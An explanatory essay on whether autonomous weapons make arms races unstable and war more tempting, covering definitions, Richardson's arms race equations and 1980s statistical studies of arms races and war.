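# Do autonomous weapons make arms races unstable and war more tempting? The argument and the arms race research of the 1980s

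## What would it mean for weapons to make an arms race unstable?

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. In an arms race, rival states build up arms unusually fast, each in response to the other. Some analysts argue that autonomous weapons, because they act at machine speed and keep getting cheaper, could prevent arms competition from ever stabilizing and make starting a war more tempting. Diplomats have discussed such weapons at the United Nations since 2013. In November 2026 the 128 countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that hosts the talks, agreed to spend two years elaborating an international instrument. Some of them had objected to the word "negotiate", AFP reported in The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

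Much of the public debate concerns law and ethics, especially whether a machine may decide to kill a person. The argument about arms races and war is a prediction about how governments will behave, and it could be correct even if every autonomous weapon obeyed the laws of war. In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) assume for the sake of argument that the weapons kill no more civilians than human soldiers do, and still expect more wars.

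### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The definition above follows the US Department of Defense's 2023 directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. It covers weapons that an operator watches and can stop, as long as they can pick and attack targets without waiting for the operator. A weapon falls outside the definition when a person has chosen the target. A missile that homes in on a tank a gunner has picked is only "semi-autonomous", however advanced its guidance, and so is one sent against a particular formation of tanks. A weapon sent to look for any tank of a certain model is autonomous, because a model is too broad to count as a chosen target.

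Israel's Harpy is the standard example. It is a small uncrewed aircraft that carries a warhead and is built to destroy radars. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law, describes how it works in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). Soldiers can launch it towards an area without knowing where any radar stands. It circles there, picks up radar signals, compares each one with a stored library of hostile air-defence systems and dives on a match. If the radar stops emitting, the Harpy breaks off the attack. People decide beforehand that enemy radars are legitimate targets, put the library together and set how close a match must be, but nobody picks the particular radar that the Harpy hits.

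The maker's brochure, IAI's *HARPY* (2025), advertises the weapon as "fully autonomous". UN delegates to the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS) provisionally agreed, in the group's *Rolling text* (2025), on wording under which a weapon still counts as such a system when a human operator sets the parameters of its targets. Harpy's library would therefore not exempt it.

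A remotely piloted drone may look much like an autonomous weapon in the air. The Harop, which the same company developed from the Harpy, also circles and dives, but a distant operator watches its camera feed and selects the target. AI that only advises commanders is even less like an autonomous weapon, because it does not fire. It might sift intelligence and propose targets, but a person decides what to attack and which weapon to use. Such a program may still speed up a war considerably and mislead the people who rely on it.

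These boundaries are less clear in practice. Some weapons could run a whole attack alone, but their owners choose not to let them. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril. The company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final call on each target. That restraint is a matter of policy and could change quickly. Definitions also vary. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, Altmann and Sauer (2017) call the guns and interceptors that already shoot down incoming missiles "automatic", and keep "autonomous" for machines that can roam open ground and attack many kinds of target. They therefore wrote that autonomous weapons were not yet operational, whereas the Harpy arguably met the American definition in the early 1990s. The broader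 American definition is more useful here because it lets weapons with decades of service count as evidence.

### Three kinds of instability

"Unstable" has at least three meanings in this debate, and switching between them causes much confusion. Altmann and Sauer take two of them from a 1985 report by the Office of Technology Assessment, then a research office of the US Congress. Arms race stability is the tendency of a competition in arms to level off. A new weapon upsets it if the rival responds with weapons of its own, which then leads the first side to deploy even more. Crisis stability means that neither side gains by striking first during a crisis. The report's main concern was weapons that reward attacking before anyone has had time to check the information and think through the options.

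The remaining meaning is inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict widens without any government intending it. Michael Haas, a security researcher at ETH Zurich, treats it as a separate question in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, published in The National Interest. He uses the phrase more narrowly, for conventional attacks that accidentally threaten an opponent's nuclear forces.

An invented case shows how far these can come apart. Arvia and Belmar are neighbours with ten missiles each, in silos so deep in the mountains that no attack can reach them. Each government wants ten more missiles than it counted across the border last year. Both go to twenty, then thirty, then forty, and nothing in the rule ever stops them. The arms race is as unstable as it could be. A crisis between the two would still be fairly calm, because the side that fired first would destroy none of the other's missiles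 and would suffer the full reply. (Had each government wanted ten missiles plus half the rival's number, both would have crept up towards twenty and stayed there.)

Suppose instead that each country has twenty bombers, parked wing to wing on a single airfield. Neither wants more, so spending is flat and there is no arms race. But a surprise raid would destroy eighteen of the twenty, so each government knows that it will fight with twenty bombers if it attacks first and with two if it waits. The first-strike advantage is how much better off a side is if it attacks first than if it is attacked first. This advantage may not matter in quiet years, but in a crisis it gives two governments that would both prefer peace a reason to attack.

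Now suppose each country has twenty missiles in the mountains, no bombers, and some armed patrol drones along the border with software that returns fire. Sunlight flashes off a windscreen, and one drone's software classifies it as a rocket launch, the sort of false cue Altmann and Sauer suggest. The drone shoots, the one opposite shoots back, and others nearby join in. The two governments are now in a battle that neither ordered, even though there was no arms race and no advantage in striking first.

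In real rivalries, arms races and the fear of a first strike affect each other. Altmann and Sauer point out that the Cold War arms race produced missiles that carried several warheads, each with its own target, and that these missiles increased the fear of a first strike. Years earlier, that fear had also fed the race by giving both superpowers a motive to put missiles on submarines. Because the submarines were hard to find and destroy, this step in the arms race made a disarming first strike less promising.

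### Why states arm when nobody wants a war

Arvia's missile rule looks foolish if neither country plans to attack. The usual explanation is the security dilemma, which the political scientist Robert Jervis made central to the study of war in *Cooperation under the security dilemma* (1978). No authority above states protects them, so each must protect itself, and the steps that make one state safer tend to make others less safe. Arvia buys missiles to deter Belmar. Belmar sees only more missiles pointed at it and buys some too, and Arvia takes that purchase as proof that it was right to worry.

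Jervis argues that the severity of the dilemma depends on the balance between offence and defence (whether attacking is easier than holding on to what one has) and on whether a state can tell a rival's defensive preparations from offensive ones. A government can buy fortress guns set in concrete without alarming its neighbours because the guns do not threaten them, but tanks can be used to defend a country or to invade one. Of the four possible combinations, the most dangerous is the one in which attack has the advantage and states cannot tell the two kinds of preparation apart.

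The offence-defence balance involves two questions. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to cancel a dollar that its rival spends on attack. If it must spend more, every purchase by the rival calls for a larger one in return, and the race tends to continue. The second, which matters in crises, is whether it is better to strike or to wait, given the forces both sides already have. A new weapon can favour offence on one question and defence on the other, which is one reason why saying only that a technology "favours the offence" settles so little.

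Autonomy makes a rival's forces harder to assess. A drone that guards a border can usually cross it too. Altmann and Sauer add that an autonomous weapon and a remotely controlled one may look identical from outside, since the difference lies in the software. A government that cannot inspect its rival's software has to guess which kind it faces, and cautious governments tend to assume the worst.

Such fears can lead to two kinds of early attack. A state attacks preemptively because it thinks the other side is about to strike, and it starts a preventive war because it expects waiting to be worse. The usual example of preemption is Israel's attack on Egypt's airfields in June 1967, when Egyptian troops had massed in the Sinai, although historians still argue about how close Egypt was to attacking. Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 was preventive, because Israel feared what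 Iraq might be able to do years later and did not expect an Iraqi attack that week.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. If Arvia and Belmar scatter their bombers over fifty airfields, they remove most of the reason for a preemptive attack. But scattering bombers does little to dissuade an Arvian government that sees Belmar's economy growing twice as fast as its own and concludes that it would win a war this year but lose one ten years from now.

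### The argument as a chain of claims

Different authors press different parts of the case against autonomous weapons. Laid end to end, it comes to six claims.

1. Cheap weapons speed up arming. When each weapon costs little and much of its value lies in software that engineers can copy, a government can answer a rival's purchase sooner, and states that could never afford a modern air force can join in. (Whether today's competition counts as a race is a further question.)
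2. Arming drains the economy. The economic drain, also called the defence burden, is what a state gives up each year to keep pace in an arms race. It includes engineers and factories as well as money.
3. The drain makes early war attractive. A government that expects to pay this bill every year, or to fall behind once it no longer can, may come to prefer a war now. This would be a preventive war.
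4. Fast weapons reward the first strike. If a swarm of drones can wreck air bases and command posts before the defenders respond, the side that waits stands to lose a great deal. The National Interest essay has a variant. An autonomous weapon may be easy to destroy before activation and hard to find afterwards, so each side has a reason to hit the other's weapons early and to activate its own early. The danger here is preemptive attack.
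5. Machine-speed fighting escapes control. When one side's software responds to the other's faster than a person can read a screen, a false alarm can turn into a battle before any official is able to call it off.
6. Fewer soldiers at risk makes war easier to choose. Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect a government that attacks a much weaker country with machines to meet less anger at home. Between equals they expect more small clashes, some of which may grow.

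The claims about price, drain and early war form a sequence in which each depends on the one before. If cheap weapons speed up arming but the extra arming costs little, states face no growing expense that would push them to fight early. The claims about the first strike and machine speed do not depend on that sequence. Two states with small, steady military budgets could still have forces that reward a surprise attack, or drones that start shooting at each other by mistake.

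Some of the claims reinforce one another. A state that fears a first strike has a motive to let software return fire without human approval, because a person would take too long to decide, and this makes a loss of control more likely. A false alarm is also more dangerous when striking first brings an advantage. The absence of soldiers at risk strengthens almost all the other claims because it removes a reason to avoid war. A government weighing war against another decade of arming, or against the risk of being hit first, becomes slightly more inclined to choose war. Altmann and Sauer argue that low cost, few casualties and swarms together strengthen the incentive to attack first, though they grant that a weapon's low cost need not by itself make its use more likely.

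Other claims conflict with each other, most clearly those about spending. Suppose the price of a weapon falls by nine tenths. If both rivals respond by buying five times as many, each spends half as much as before, but if they buy twenty times as many, each spends twice as much. Cheaper weapons increase spending only when purchases grow by a larger factor than the price falls, in this case more than tenfold. If purchases grow by less than that, the rivals build up weapons faster but spend less, which weakens the supposed motive for early war. Replacing paid soldiers with machines might reduce the financial burden further.

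Cheap weapons may also discourage a first strike, because ten thousand small drones in sheds and lorries are much harder to destroy in one morning than twenty bombers on an airfield. But the same drones could also make a surprise attack possible. Fear of losing control can be dangerous, but it can also restrain governments. Haas borrows a phrase for this from the strategist Thomas Schelling, "a threat that leaves something to chance". If both governments know that their machines might escalate a crisis beyond their control, both have a reason to avoid one.

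Research from the 1980s is relevant because the claims about arming, its cost and early war would apply equally to battleships. Between roughly 1979 and 1989, as the United States and the Soviet Union built up their forces again, political scientists and economists debated many of the same questions. They counted how often confrontations between racing states ended in war, wrote equations for when a race levels off, and studied whether faith in the offensive had hurried governments into war in 1914. Their evidence came mostly from large, expensive forces that took years to build, so it is much better for testing whether arming leads to war than for testing what happens when weapons are cheap or fired by software.

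## When is an arms race mathematically unstable, and does that predict war?

The missile race between Arvia and Belmar never ended, but with slightly different aims it would have stopped at twenty missiles each. Lewis Fry Richardson, an English physicist who worked mainly on weather and turbulence, found the general rule for whether such a race stops. Richardson was a Quaker, and he began writing equations for the causes of war while serving with the Friends Ambulance Unit in the First World War. The equations reached a wide audience only in 1960, seven years after he died, in the book *Arms and Insecurity*. In *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* (2020), the economist Ron Smith compares their influence on the study of arms races with that of supply and demand on the study of markets.

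### Richardson's two equations

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

In the first equation, x is Arvia's level of arms, y is Belmar's, and dx/dt is the rate at which Arvia's level changes. The reaction coefficient k measures how strongly Arvia arms in response to Belmar's arms. If k is 0.15 a year, Arvia adds 15 units a year for every 100 that Belmar holds. The fatigue coefficient a measures how strongly the burden of Arvia's own arms holds back further arming. If a is 0.20 a year, every 100 units that Arvia holds reduce its yearly addition by 20. The grievance g is what Arvia would add each year if neither side had any arms, perhaps because it wants a lost province back. A contented government has a negative g. In the second equation, l, b and h are Belmar's reaction coefficient, fatigue coefficient and grievance.

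It follows that if both countries are unarmed and neither has a grievance, both stay unarmed. But if they disarm while the grievances remain, so that x and y are zero, their arms start rising again at the rates g and h.

Arming stops when both rates of change are zero. Each equation then describes a straight line, which gives the level at which one country would stop for any level the other might hold. The lines cross at

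x₀ = (bg + kh) / (ab − kl), y₀ = (lg + ah) / (ab − kl)

unless ab equals kl, in which case they are parallel. The existence of a crossing point does not mean that the countries will ever get there. A pencil standing on its tip is also in equilibrium, and the slightest touch knocks it over.

If Arvia permanently adds one unit of arms, Belmar raises its own level by l/b units, at which point its extra fatigue cancels its extra reaction. Arvia then adds k/a units for each of Belmar's new units, so its original unit leads it to add another kl/(ab) units. Each round of responses is smaller than the last if that number is below one, and larger if it is above one. Arming therefore levels off only if ab exceeds kl, that is, if the product of the two fatigue coefficients is greater than the product of the two reaction coefficients.

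The lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* give the formal proof. Let X and Y be the distances of the two countries from the crossing point. The grievances cancel, and combining the two equations gives

d²X/dt² + (a + b) dX/dt + (ab − kl) X = 0

The solutions are exponentials that grow or shrink at the rates

λ = ½ [ −(a + b) ± √((a − b)² + 4kl) ]

The quantity under the root cannot be negative, so both rates are real numbers and the arms levels do not cycle. The rates sum to −(a + b) and multiply to ab − kl. If ab is greater than kl, the product of the rates is positive and their sum is negative, so both rates are negative and any disturbance fades. If ab is less than kl, the product is negative, so one rate is positive and the disturbance grows.

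Grievances do not appear in the condition. They affect where arming settles, but not whether it settles. Two governments with no aggressive intentions towards each other (g and h both negative) can still keep arming without limit if their reactions outweigh their fatigue and they start with enough arms. This is an algebraic version of Jervis's security dilemma. Richardson suspected that much of what people blame on aggressive intentions is really defensiveness, which in his notation means that they mistake a large k for a large g.

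Whether a race levels off depends a good deal on what each government reacts to. If each responds to the gap between the two arsenals (y − x for Arvia) rather than to its rival's total, its own arms hold it back twice, through fatigue and by closing the gap. With any fatigue, the race then levels off. Richardson judged this version inadequate because arms races do occur, though he did not doubt that such rivalry had some effect. The original missile race between Arvia and Belmar is on the borderline. Each government wanted to lead by ten and felt no fatigue, so ab equalled kl and both arsenals grew for ever by the same amount each year.

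### Speed and acceleration

Numbers make the difference easier to see. Let the two states be identical, with k and l at 0.15, a and b at 0.20, and g and h at 1. If both start at the same level, the two equations reduce to one:

dx/dt = (k − a)x + g = −0.05x + 1

The right-hand side is zero when x is 20, so both countries stop there. If something then cuts the fatigue coefficient to 0.10, the reaction coefficient exceeds it by 0.05 and arms grow without limit, eventually doubling about every 14 years. (The first doubling comes sooner because the grievance term adds one unit every year.) If the reaction coefficient also rises, to 0.30, the margin is 0.20 and arms eventually double about every three and a half years.

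| Coefficients | Arms at the start | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.15, a = 0.20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| k = 0.15, a = 0.10 | 20 | 46 | 89 |
| k = 0.30, a = 0.10 | 20 | 180 | 1,360 |

A stable arms race can still be large and last for decades. With a at 0.20 and k at 0.19, the race is stable, but arms do not level off until they reach 100, and after 70 years the two countries are only halfway to that level.

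Richardson therefore distinguished between the speed of a race and its acceleration. Speed is how much the rivals add each year, and acceleration is whether that addition is growing. In the stable example, two countries each start at 10 and add at a rate of half a unit a year. The rate falls to a quarter of a unit once they reach 15, and to almost nothing as they near 20. In the unstable examples, every year's addition is larger than the one before. Richardson considered accelerating races the dangerous ones. Most later researchers who looked for a link with war measured only how fast budgets were rising, which groups races that will soon level off with races that will keep accelerating.

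His main example was the build-up to the First World War. He treated France and Russia as one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary as the other, and gave both sides the same coefficients because the alliances were of similar size. He could then add the two equations together and plot the yearly rise in the four countries' combined defence budget against its size. The total rose from £199.2 million in 1909 to £289.0 million in 1913. Five years of budgets gave only four points, but they lay almost exactly on a straight line.

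The slope of that line, about 0.73 a year, is Richardson's estimate of k − a. It is positive, so the race was unstable. The line reaches zero growth at a budget of about £195 million. Richardson took this to be the military spending that goodwill between the alliances, measured by their trade, would have offset. Actual spending was about £4 million above that level in 1909, and the excess slightly more than doubled every year, reaching £94 million in 1913.

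The analysis so far covers two sides, but cheap weapons could bring in more. Ron Smith points out that among three countries every pair may be stable while the group is not. With the first set of numbers above, where k is 0.15 and a is 0.20, two countries' arms settle at 20. Adding a third identical country is enough to make the race unstable. Each country now reacts to two rivals, so reaction totals 0.30 against fatigue of 0.20, and arms double about every seven years even though k and a have not changed. *A critique of the Richardson equations* (Beckmann, Gattke and colleagues, 2017) extended the model to allow for alliances, peacekeeping and random shocks, and its simulations failed to converge in many cases.

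### Would cheap autonomous weapons change the coefficients?

The argument that autonomous weapons would make an arms race unstable rests on two coefficients. The fatigue coefficient depends partly on what weapons cost. If a drone can do the work of a crewed aircraft at a tenth of the price, a force of a given strength costs less, and the fatigue coefficient falls. If factories can deliver the drones in weeks, a government can answer a rival's purchase in the same year, and the reaction coefficient rises. Both changes push the race towards instability, as in the second and third rows of the table.

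The part about fast factories is weaker than it looks, because the coefficient a does not have to represent fatigue. Ron Smith lists two other readings that leave the equation unchanged. The coefficient may measure bureaucratic inertia, or it may measure how quickly a state moves towards the level of arms it wants. Hans Rattinger works out the second reading in *Econometrics and Arms Races* (1976). Suppose Arvia wants half as many missiles as Belmar has, plus ten, and each year closes a fixed share of the gap between what it has and what it wants. That rule is Richardson's equation, where a is the share Arvia closes each year and k is half of a.

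Faster factories raise that share, but they raise a and k in the same proportion, so they don't change which of ab and kl is larger. On this reading, arming levels off whenever each side wants less than one extra missile for each extra missile the other side has, however quickly either can build them. Faster production gets both countries to that level sooner. It could make the race unstable only if it changed what governments want, for instance by making them so afraid of a sudden surge by their rival that they insist on a larger margin.

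Short-lived weapons might even make an arms race more stable. If x counts usable weapons, the coefficient on a state's own arms must also include wear and obsolescence. Suppose drones last four years and aircraft last thirty. The government would then have to replace roughly a quarter of its drones each year just to maintain the fleet, which slows the build-up much as fatigue does.

The effect of price is harder to judge because it depends on what x measures. Suppose x is military spending and governments react to each other's budgets. A billion dollars burdens an economy equally whether it buys ten thousand drones or ten jets, so cheaper weapons don't change the fatigue coefficient. The reaction coefficient need not change either, since a dollar now buys more for both Belmar and Arvia. But if x is military capability, such as the number of drones ready to fly, a price cut lowers the fatigue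 *per drone* because each drone costs its owner less. That may turn a stable race into an unstable one.

The two versions make different assumptions about what governments watch in a rival and what eventually makes them stop. Switching between them can therefore turn a stable race into an unstable one, which converting dollars into euros could never do. Richardson's equations fit either version, and he was rather vague on the point himself. At times he treated x as spending, and at other times as "threats minus co-operation", with spending as an imperfect measure.

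A race in firepower can also continue without a race in spending. If both countries froze their arms budgets for good while the price of a given amount of firepower fell by a tenth every year, the firepower each side bought in a year would double about every six and a half years. An analyst who counted drones would see a runaway race, even though spending was flat. The instability that cheaper weapons most plausibly cause is therefore in firepower, and it is not obviously the kind that drains an economy and makes early war attractive.

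There is also reason to doubt that the lines are straight. Ron Smith reports that the economists Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator argued in 1999 that new military technologies bring increasing returns to scale, meaning that each further unit of capability costs less than the one before. Software seems a good example, since it is expensive to write but nearly free to copy. With increasing returns, the lines bend and may cross more than once, so the same two rivals could settle at either a low or a high level of arms. Cheap autonomous weapons might then move them from the low level to the high one without starting an endless buildup. That would still be bad, but an arms control agreement could in principle bring both countries back down.

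### A simulated race

Richardson's equations also underlie a recent simulation of a race in autonomous weapons. Laura Wilmes and Rob van Waas of TNO, a Dutch research institute, present it in *Understanding Arms Races for Autonomous Military Capabilities* (2024), published in a NATO review. They began with a 1984 computer version of the equations that represented the nuclear race between the United States and the Soviet Union. They then added budgets, procurement and technology after consulting the literature and interviewing Dutch defence modellers, officers and manufacturers.

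The model has two countries. The leading power has the larger economy, better weapons and quicker procurement, while the rising power grows faster. Each country estimates the strength of the other's autonomous forces, and may be wrong by about 25% in either direction. It decides how large a margin of superiority it wants, then orders weapons to reach that margin as far as its budget allows. It retires old weapons, and its new ones have the latest technology. Both economies and AI advance at fixed rates, whatever happens. The leading power also has stricter ethical standards, which the model represents as a need for more operators per weapon and longer training.

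Wilmes and van Waas ran the model 5,000 times, for 30 simulated years each time, with different combinations of values. They counted a run as an arms race if either country's defence spending rose by more than 50% within five years, or about 8.5% a year. About 40% of the runs qualified, although the paper's abstract gives the share as "most". Both countries were raising their spending in about four fifths of those races. Races were more common when the two countries revised their desired margins quickly, which is the nearest thing in the model to a high reaction coefficient, and when the rising power could build advanced weapons.

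In some of the races, the leading power only just stayed ahead, and then its spending flattened out. These races pass the 50% test but are stable in Richardson's sense, so the 40% figure measures speed and does not show how many races would have gone on forever.

The leading power had good reason to avoid racing, because it finished with the more effective autonomous force in 50% of the runs without a race and only 26% of those with one. Wilmes and van Waas then tried some policies, including one in which both countries agreed that their weapons would act only after a human approved the action. Under that policy, races fell from 40% of runs to 29%, and the leading power won only 12% of those races. This is as close as the study comes to comparing autonomous weapons with non-autonomous ones, and it suggests that autonomy adds to racing without being the main cause. Wilmes and van Waas nevertheless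 warn in their discussion that such a limit makes races worse, because the two sides can then compete only in numbers. That is hard to reconcile with the drop to 29%, unless the remaining races were fiercer.

Obstruction worked better, at least in the simulation. When the leading power cut the rising one off from money, scientists and components such as chips, only 10% of runs became arms races. When the two countries obstructed each other, none did. But the model includes no cost for such a campaign and leaves out the trade and goodwill it would destroy.

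The percentages are shares of the combinations that Wilmes and van Waas chose to try, not probabilities for the real world. They say they wanted to find the conditions under which races occur, not to forecast them. The model leaves out war, diplomacy and third countries, so the simulation is relevant to whether autonomous weapons contribute to an arms race but cannot show what the race leads to.

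### From instability to war

Richardson's equations have no variable for war. Under them, arsenals in an unstable race grow without limit, and a critic told Richardson that this looked more like bankruptcy than war. Using the equations to predict war requires some link between that growth and a decision to fight. One way to test for such a link is to take many past races, work out which were unstable, and check whether those were the ones that ended in war.

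In *Arms Race Instability and War* (1980), the political scientist Theresa Clair Smith examined a list of wars between states compiled by J. David Singer and Melvin Small, and found that an arms race had preceded half of them. (Richardson, who relied on historians' accounts, had found arms races mentioned for only 10 of 84 wars between 1820 and 1929, so the count depends heavily on who compiles it.) Many wars therefore have nothing to do with arms races. She also noted that some races end peacefully, so the existence of a race is a poor warning sign by itself. She claimed that the mathematical stability of a race over a limited period indicates whether to expect war at its end.

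This account comes from the article's abstract, which does not name the races, explain how she estimated their stability or set the time limit, or report how many outcomes her method got right. It also does not mention economic strain. Later writers do not supply these details. The strategist Colin Gray (1982), in *Understanding the Arms Race*, cites her only for the observation that some wars have followed arms races and others have not. She therefore claims that a link exists, but the abstract gives no success rate to show how strong it is.

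Some limit on time seems necessary, because "unstable" in the mathematics describes what happens if a process goes on for ever. When reaction exceeds fatigue by 0.01, arms take about 70 years to double, whereas Richardson's estimate for the years before 1914 implies that they doubled in about one year. Both races are unstable, but only the second could alarm a government during its term of office.

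Any test built this way can also mislead, because war cuts an arms race short. If a race would have levelled off after ten years but war breaks out in the fourth, the records contain only the steep early years, which look much like the start of a race that never levels off. A race that ends peacefully stays in the records until it flattens. Governments that expect to be fighting soon also spend as fast as they can. For both reasons, races that ended in war would tend to look unstable even if instability had caused none of the wars. A convincing test would have to estimate stability from data that stop well before the outcome, and then predict that outcome.

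### Can anyone measure stability?

Even without that trap, it is difficult to tell whether a past race was stable. For example, suppose two invented races between identical states both begin at an arms level of 20. In the first, fatigue exceeds reaction by 0.01 and the grievance is 1, so arms eventually level off at 100. In the second, reaction exceeds fatigue by 0.01 and the grievance is 0.6, so arms never level off. After ten years, arms stand at 27.6 in the first race and 28.4 in the second, a difference of about 3%. Few military budgets are that accurate, so ten years of figures would not be enough to tell the two races apart.

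Rattinger reviewed the statistical problems in 1976. Many races last only a few years, so researchers have few observations, and an equation with enough terms will fit a few points even if it is wrong. He calculated that with six observations and four explanatory variables, an equation must account for more than 99% of the variation to be statistically significant by the usual standard. This forces researchers to use very simple models, even when they know that something important is missing.

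Rattinger then took up a concern that Urs Luterbacher, another arms race researcher, had raised the year before. Luterbacher suspected that least squares, the standard way of fitting a line to data, makes unstable races look more stable than they are. Rattinger found that the mathematical literature contradicted this for long series of data. If the random disturbances are well behaved, the estimates for an exploding process get closer to the true values as observations accumulate.

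Arms races, however, do not produce long series. Leonid Hurwicz had proved in 1950 that the estimates are too low for short series that are stable. In the worst case, with four observations, they are only 73% of the true value. Rattinger could find no research on short unstable series, which matter most here. He thought Luterbacher's bias might appear in them and called for computer experiments to find out.

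Another error can bias the estimates the other way. A crisis that raises this year's budget usually raises next year's too, so the disturbances are not independent, and collecting more data does not correct the resulting bias. Suppose 90% of any departure from the settled level survives into the following year, and half of each random shock carries over as well. Rattinger's formula implies that least squares would estimate the 90% as nearly 97%. A disturbance that loses half its force in under seven years would then appear to take about twenty. At 100% it would never fade, so an ordinary stable race can look almost unstable.

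Researchers can't simply correct for these errors, because the size of the errors depends on the coefficients they are trying to estimate. All of these errors could have affected Theresa Smith's classification of races as stable or unstable, and Richardson's as well. Rattinger says an earlier book of his shows that the pre-1914 budgets contradict Richardson's model, despite the neat straight line.

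Later research has not supported the equations much better. Ron Smith reports that most surveys find only limited evidence that rivals' spending follows equations of this type with steady coefficients. India and Pakistan were the most promising pair. Their military budgets from 1962 to 1997 showed a fairly regular pattern of action and reaction, but it seems to have broken down at about the time both countries went nuclear. Estimates also depend on which exchange rate a researcher uses, whether the researcher measures budgets or warheads, and which other variables are in the equation. A researcher can therefore keep trying versions until one confirms what he or she already believed.

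### Is there such a thing as an arms race?

Some critics see a more basic problem than measurement. Two countries' military budgets can grow along the same curve even if neither is reacting to the other. Each may have a powerful arms industry that wants more orders every year, or both may be arming against a third country. Ron Smith notes that these explanations predict the same exponential growth as Richardson's, so a good fit does not show which is right. He quotes the peace researcher Dieter Senghaas, who called the action-reaction account "highly dubious, if not completely false" and held that states arm mainly for reasons of their own.

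Gray went further and suggested that the arms race might be mainly a metaphor. States that think they may have to fight each other naturally prepare their forces, and wars seldom break out between states that had never considered each other enemies. Military build-ups would therefore precede many wars even if they did nothing to cause them. Gray also doubted that anyone could distinguish "arms races" from the ordinary preparations of hostile states in a way that other researchers would recognise.

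Gray's best evidence came from the Soviet Union. Around 1970, American opponents of Safeguard, a system for shooting down missiles, argued that it would provoke the Soviets into building more missiles to overwhelm it. A 1972 treaty effectively ended Safeguard, but the Soviets still deployed forces well suited to defeating it. Gray argued that Soviet planners wanted those weapons for their own purposes and followed their own five-year plans. On this account, k was close to zero for that programme, and American restraint achieved very little.

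But Gray did not hold to the strong version of his thesis. Later in the same essay he writes that there certainly is an arms race, in which the Soviets have been running and the Americans only jogging. He also accepts that a large change in total American defence spending eventually affected the Soviet total, and that Soviet forces looked for tactical answers to particular American weapons. Between those two levels, he could not find a reaction to each major programme. His argument is about where to look for k, so it does not show that k is zero.

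Rattinger offers another reason why one-sided restraint might go unanswered, even if states do react to each other's arms. Richardson's equations assume that a state responds to a cut in its rival's arms as strongly as to an increase, but governments may well match every increase and ignore the cuts. In that case, reaction would push arms levels up but never down, and a country that disarmed first could not tell from its rival's lack of response whether its own earlier build-up had provoked anyone.

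## How often have arms races ended in war?

Researchers can count how often arms races end in war without settling Gray's doubts about why states arm. Whether Arvia arms because of Belmar or because its generals like new tanks, a researcher can look for periods when both countries armed quickly and check what happened next. Wallace (1979) did this for the great powers in *Arms Races and Escalation*. Of the serious disputes between two great powers, 23 of the 28 that followed an arms race became wars, compared with 3 of the 71 that did not follow one.

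War followed in 82% of the cases with an arms race and 4% of those without one. If arms races made no difference, only about seven of the 26 wars should have followed one. Political scientists argued for the next two decades about how much of this gap was real.

### Wallace's index

Michael Wallace, a political scientist at the University of British Columbia, studied serious militarized disputes between great powers. A militarized dispute is a confrontation in which a state threatens, displays or uses force, whether or not war follows. For each pair of opponents, he estimated how fast each state's military spending was growing before the dispute, then multiplied the two growth rates. He based each estimate on a smooth curve fitted to the state's yearly spending, so that one unusual year would not affect the result too much.

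Multiplying the two sides' growth rates is a simple way to look for build-ups on both sides. If Arvia's spending is growing by 12% a year and Belmar's by 10%, the index is 120. If Belmar's is growing by only 1%, the index is 12. Adding the rates would give 22 and 13, which are much closer together. Wallace classed a dispute as following an arms race if its index was high enough.

His article appeared in March 1979, three months before Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II, a treaty to cap the superpowers' long-range nuclear missiles and bombers. Opponents of the treaty wanted the United States to build more weapons, and the usual theory of deterrence gave them some support. Kugler, Organski and Fox (1980) set out the official reasoning in *Deterrence and the Arms Race*. A state prevents an attack by being able to retaliate, so when its rival builds more weapons, it must build more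 too. On this view, racing keeps the peace unless the two sides agree on limits. Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, preferred to maintain the nuclear balance through treaties but kept open the option of acting unilaterally.

Kugler and colleagues doubted that nuclear weapons deterred as reliably as deterrence theory required. The Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948, and China attacked American troops in Korea in 1950, although neither could have retaliated with a nuclear strike on the United States. Richardson had earlier tested the proverb that a state which wants peace should prepare for war. He compared the military spending of 15 countries in the three years before the First World War with what happened to them during it, and found no significant evidence that arms had kept countries out of the war or reduced their losses.

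Wallace's result was much worse for the proverb, because it implied that racing made war about twenty times as likely once a dispute had begun. He concluded that arms races were at least an early warning of escalation and might well play a central part in it, and he noted the implications for SALT II. A treaty that slows a race makes war less likely if races cause wars, but it may just remove the warning if that is all they provide.

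### The critics recount

The world wars supplied most of Wallace's evidence. He counted them oddly, splitting each war into pairs of opposing states and entering every pair separately. When Germany and Austria-Hungary went to war with Britain, France and Russia in August 1914, he counted six wars. He even had an entry for the Soviet Union and Japan in 1945, when the Second World War was nearly over.

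Pairs of countries that fought in the same war are not independent pieces of evidence, and treating them as such counts one war several times. Britain, for example, had no quarrel of its own with Austria-Hungary that would have led to war in 1914. The two fought because their allies were already fighting. Erich Weede raised objections of this kind in 1980, as did Michael Altfeld in 1983, and Wallace replied to both.

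The index was also flawed because it could class one state's preparations for an attack as an arms race. If one state's spending grows by 60% a year and the other's by 2%, the index is again 120, although only the first is arming quickly. A government that plans to conquer its neighbour might arm in this way, and war would then tend to follow.

Other critics, including Henk Houweling and Jan Siccama in 1981, questioned the choice of cases, which affects the percentages. If a researcher adds a hundred minor naval incidents that nobody wanted to fight over, the share of disputes that become wars falls, especially in whichever group receives the incidents.

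Paul Diehl tried to repeat Wallace's study in 1983. He could not reproduce Wallace's index, whose scores Wallace had never made public, so he built his own. He counted an arms race only if both sides' spending had grown quickly on average over a set period, and he treated each dispute as a single event however many states took part. This gave him 86 disputes between great powers from 1816 to 1970. Morrow (1989) reports in *A Twist of Truth* that only 3 of the 12 disputes that followed an arms race became wars (25%), compared with 10 of the other 74 (14%). Thus 10 of the 13 wars in Diehl's study had no arms race before them, whereas Wallace had found one before 23 of his 26.

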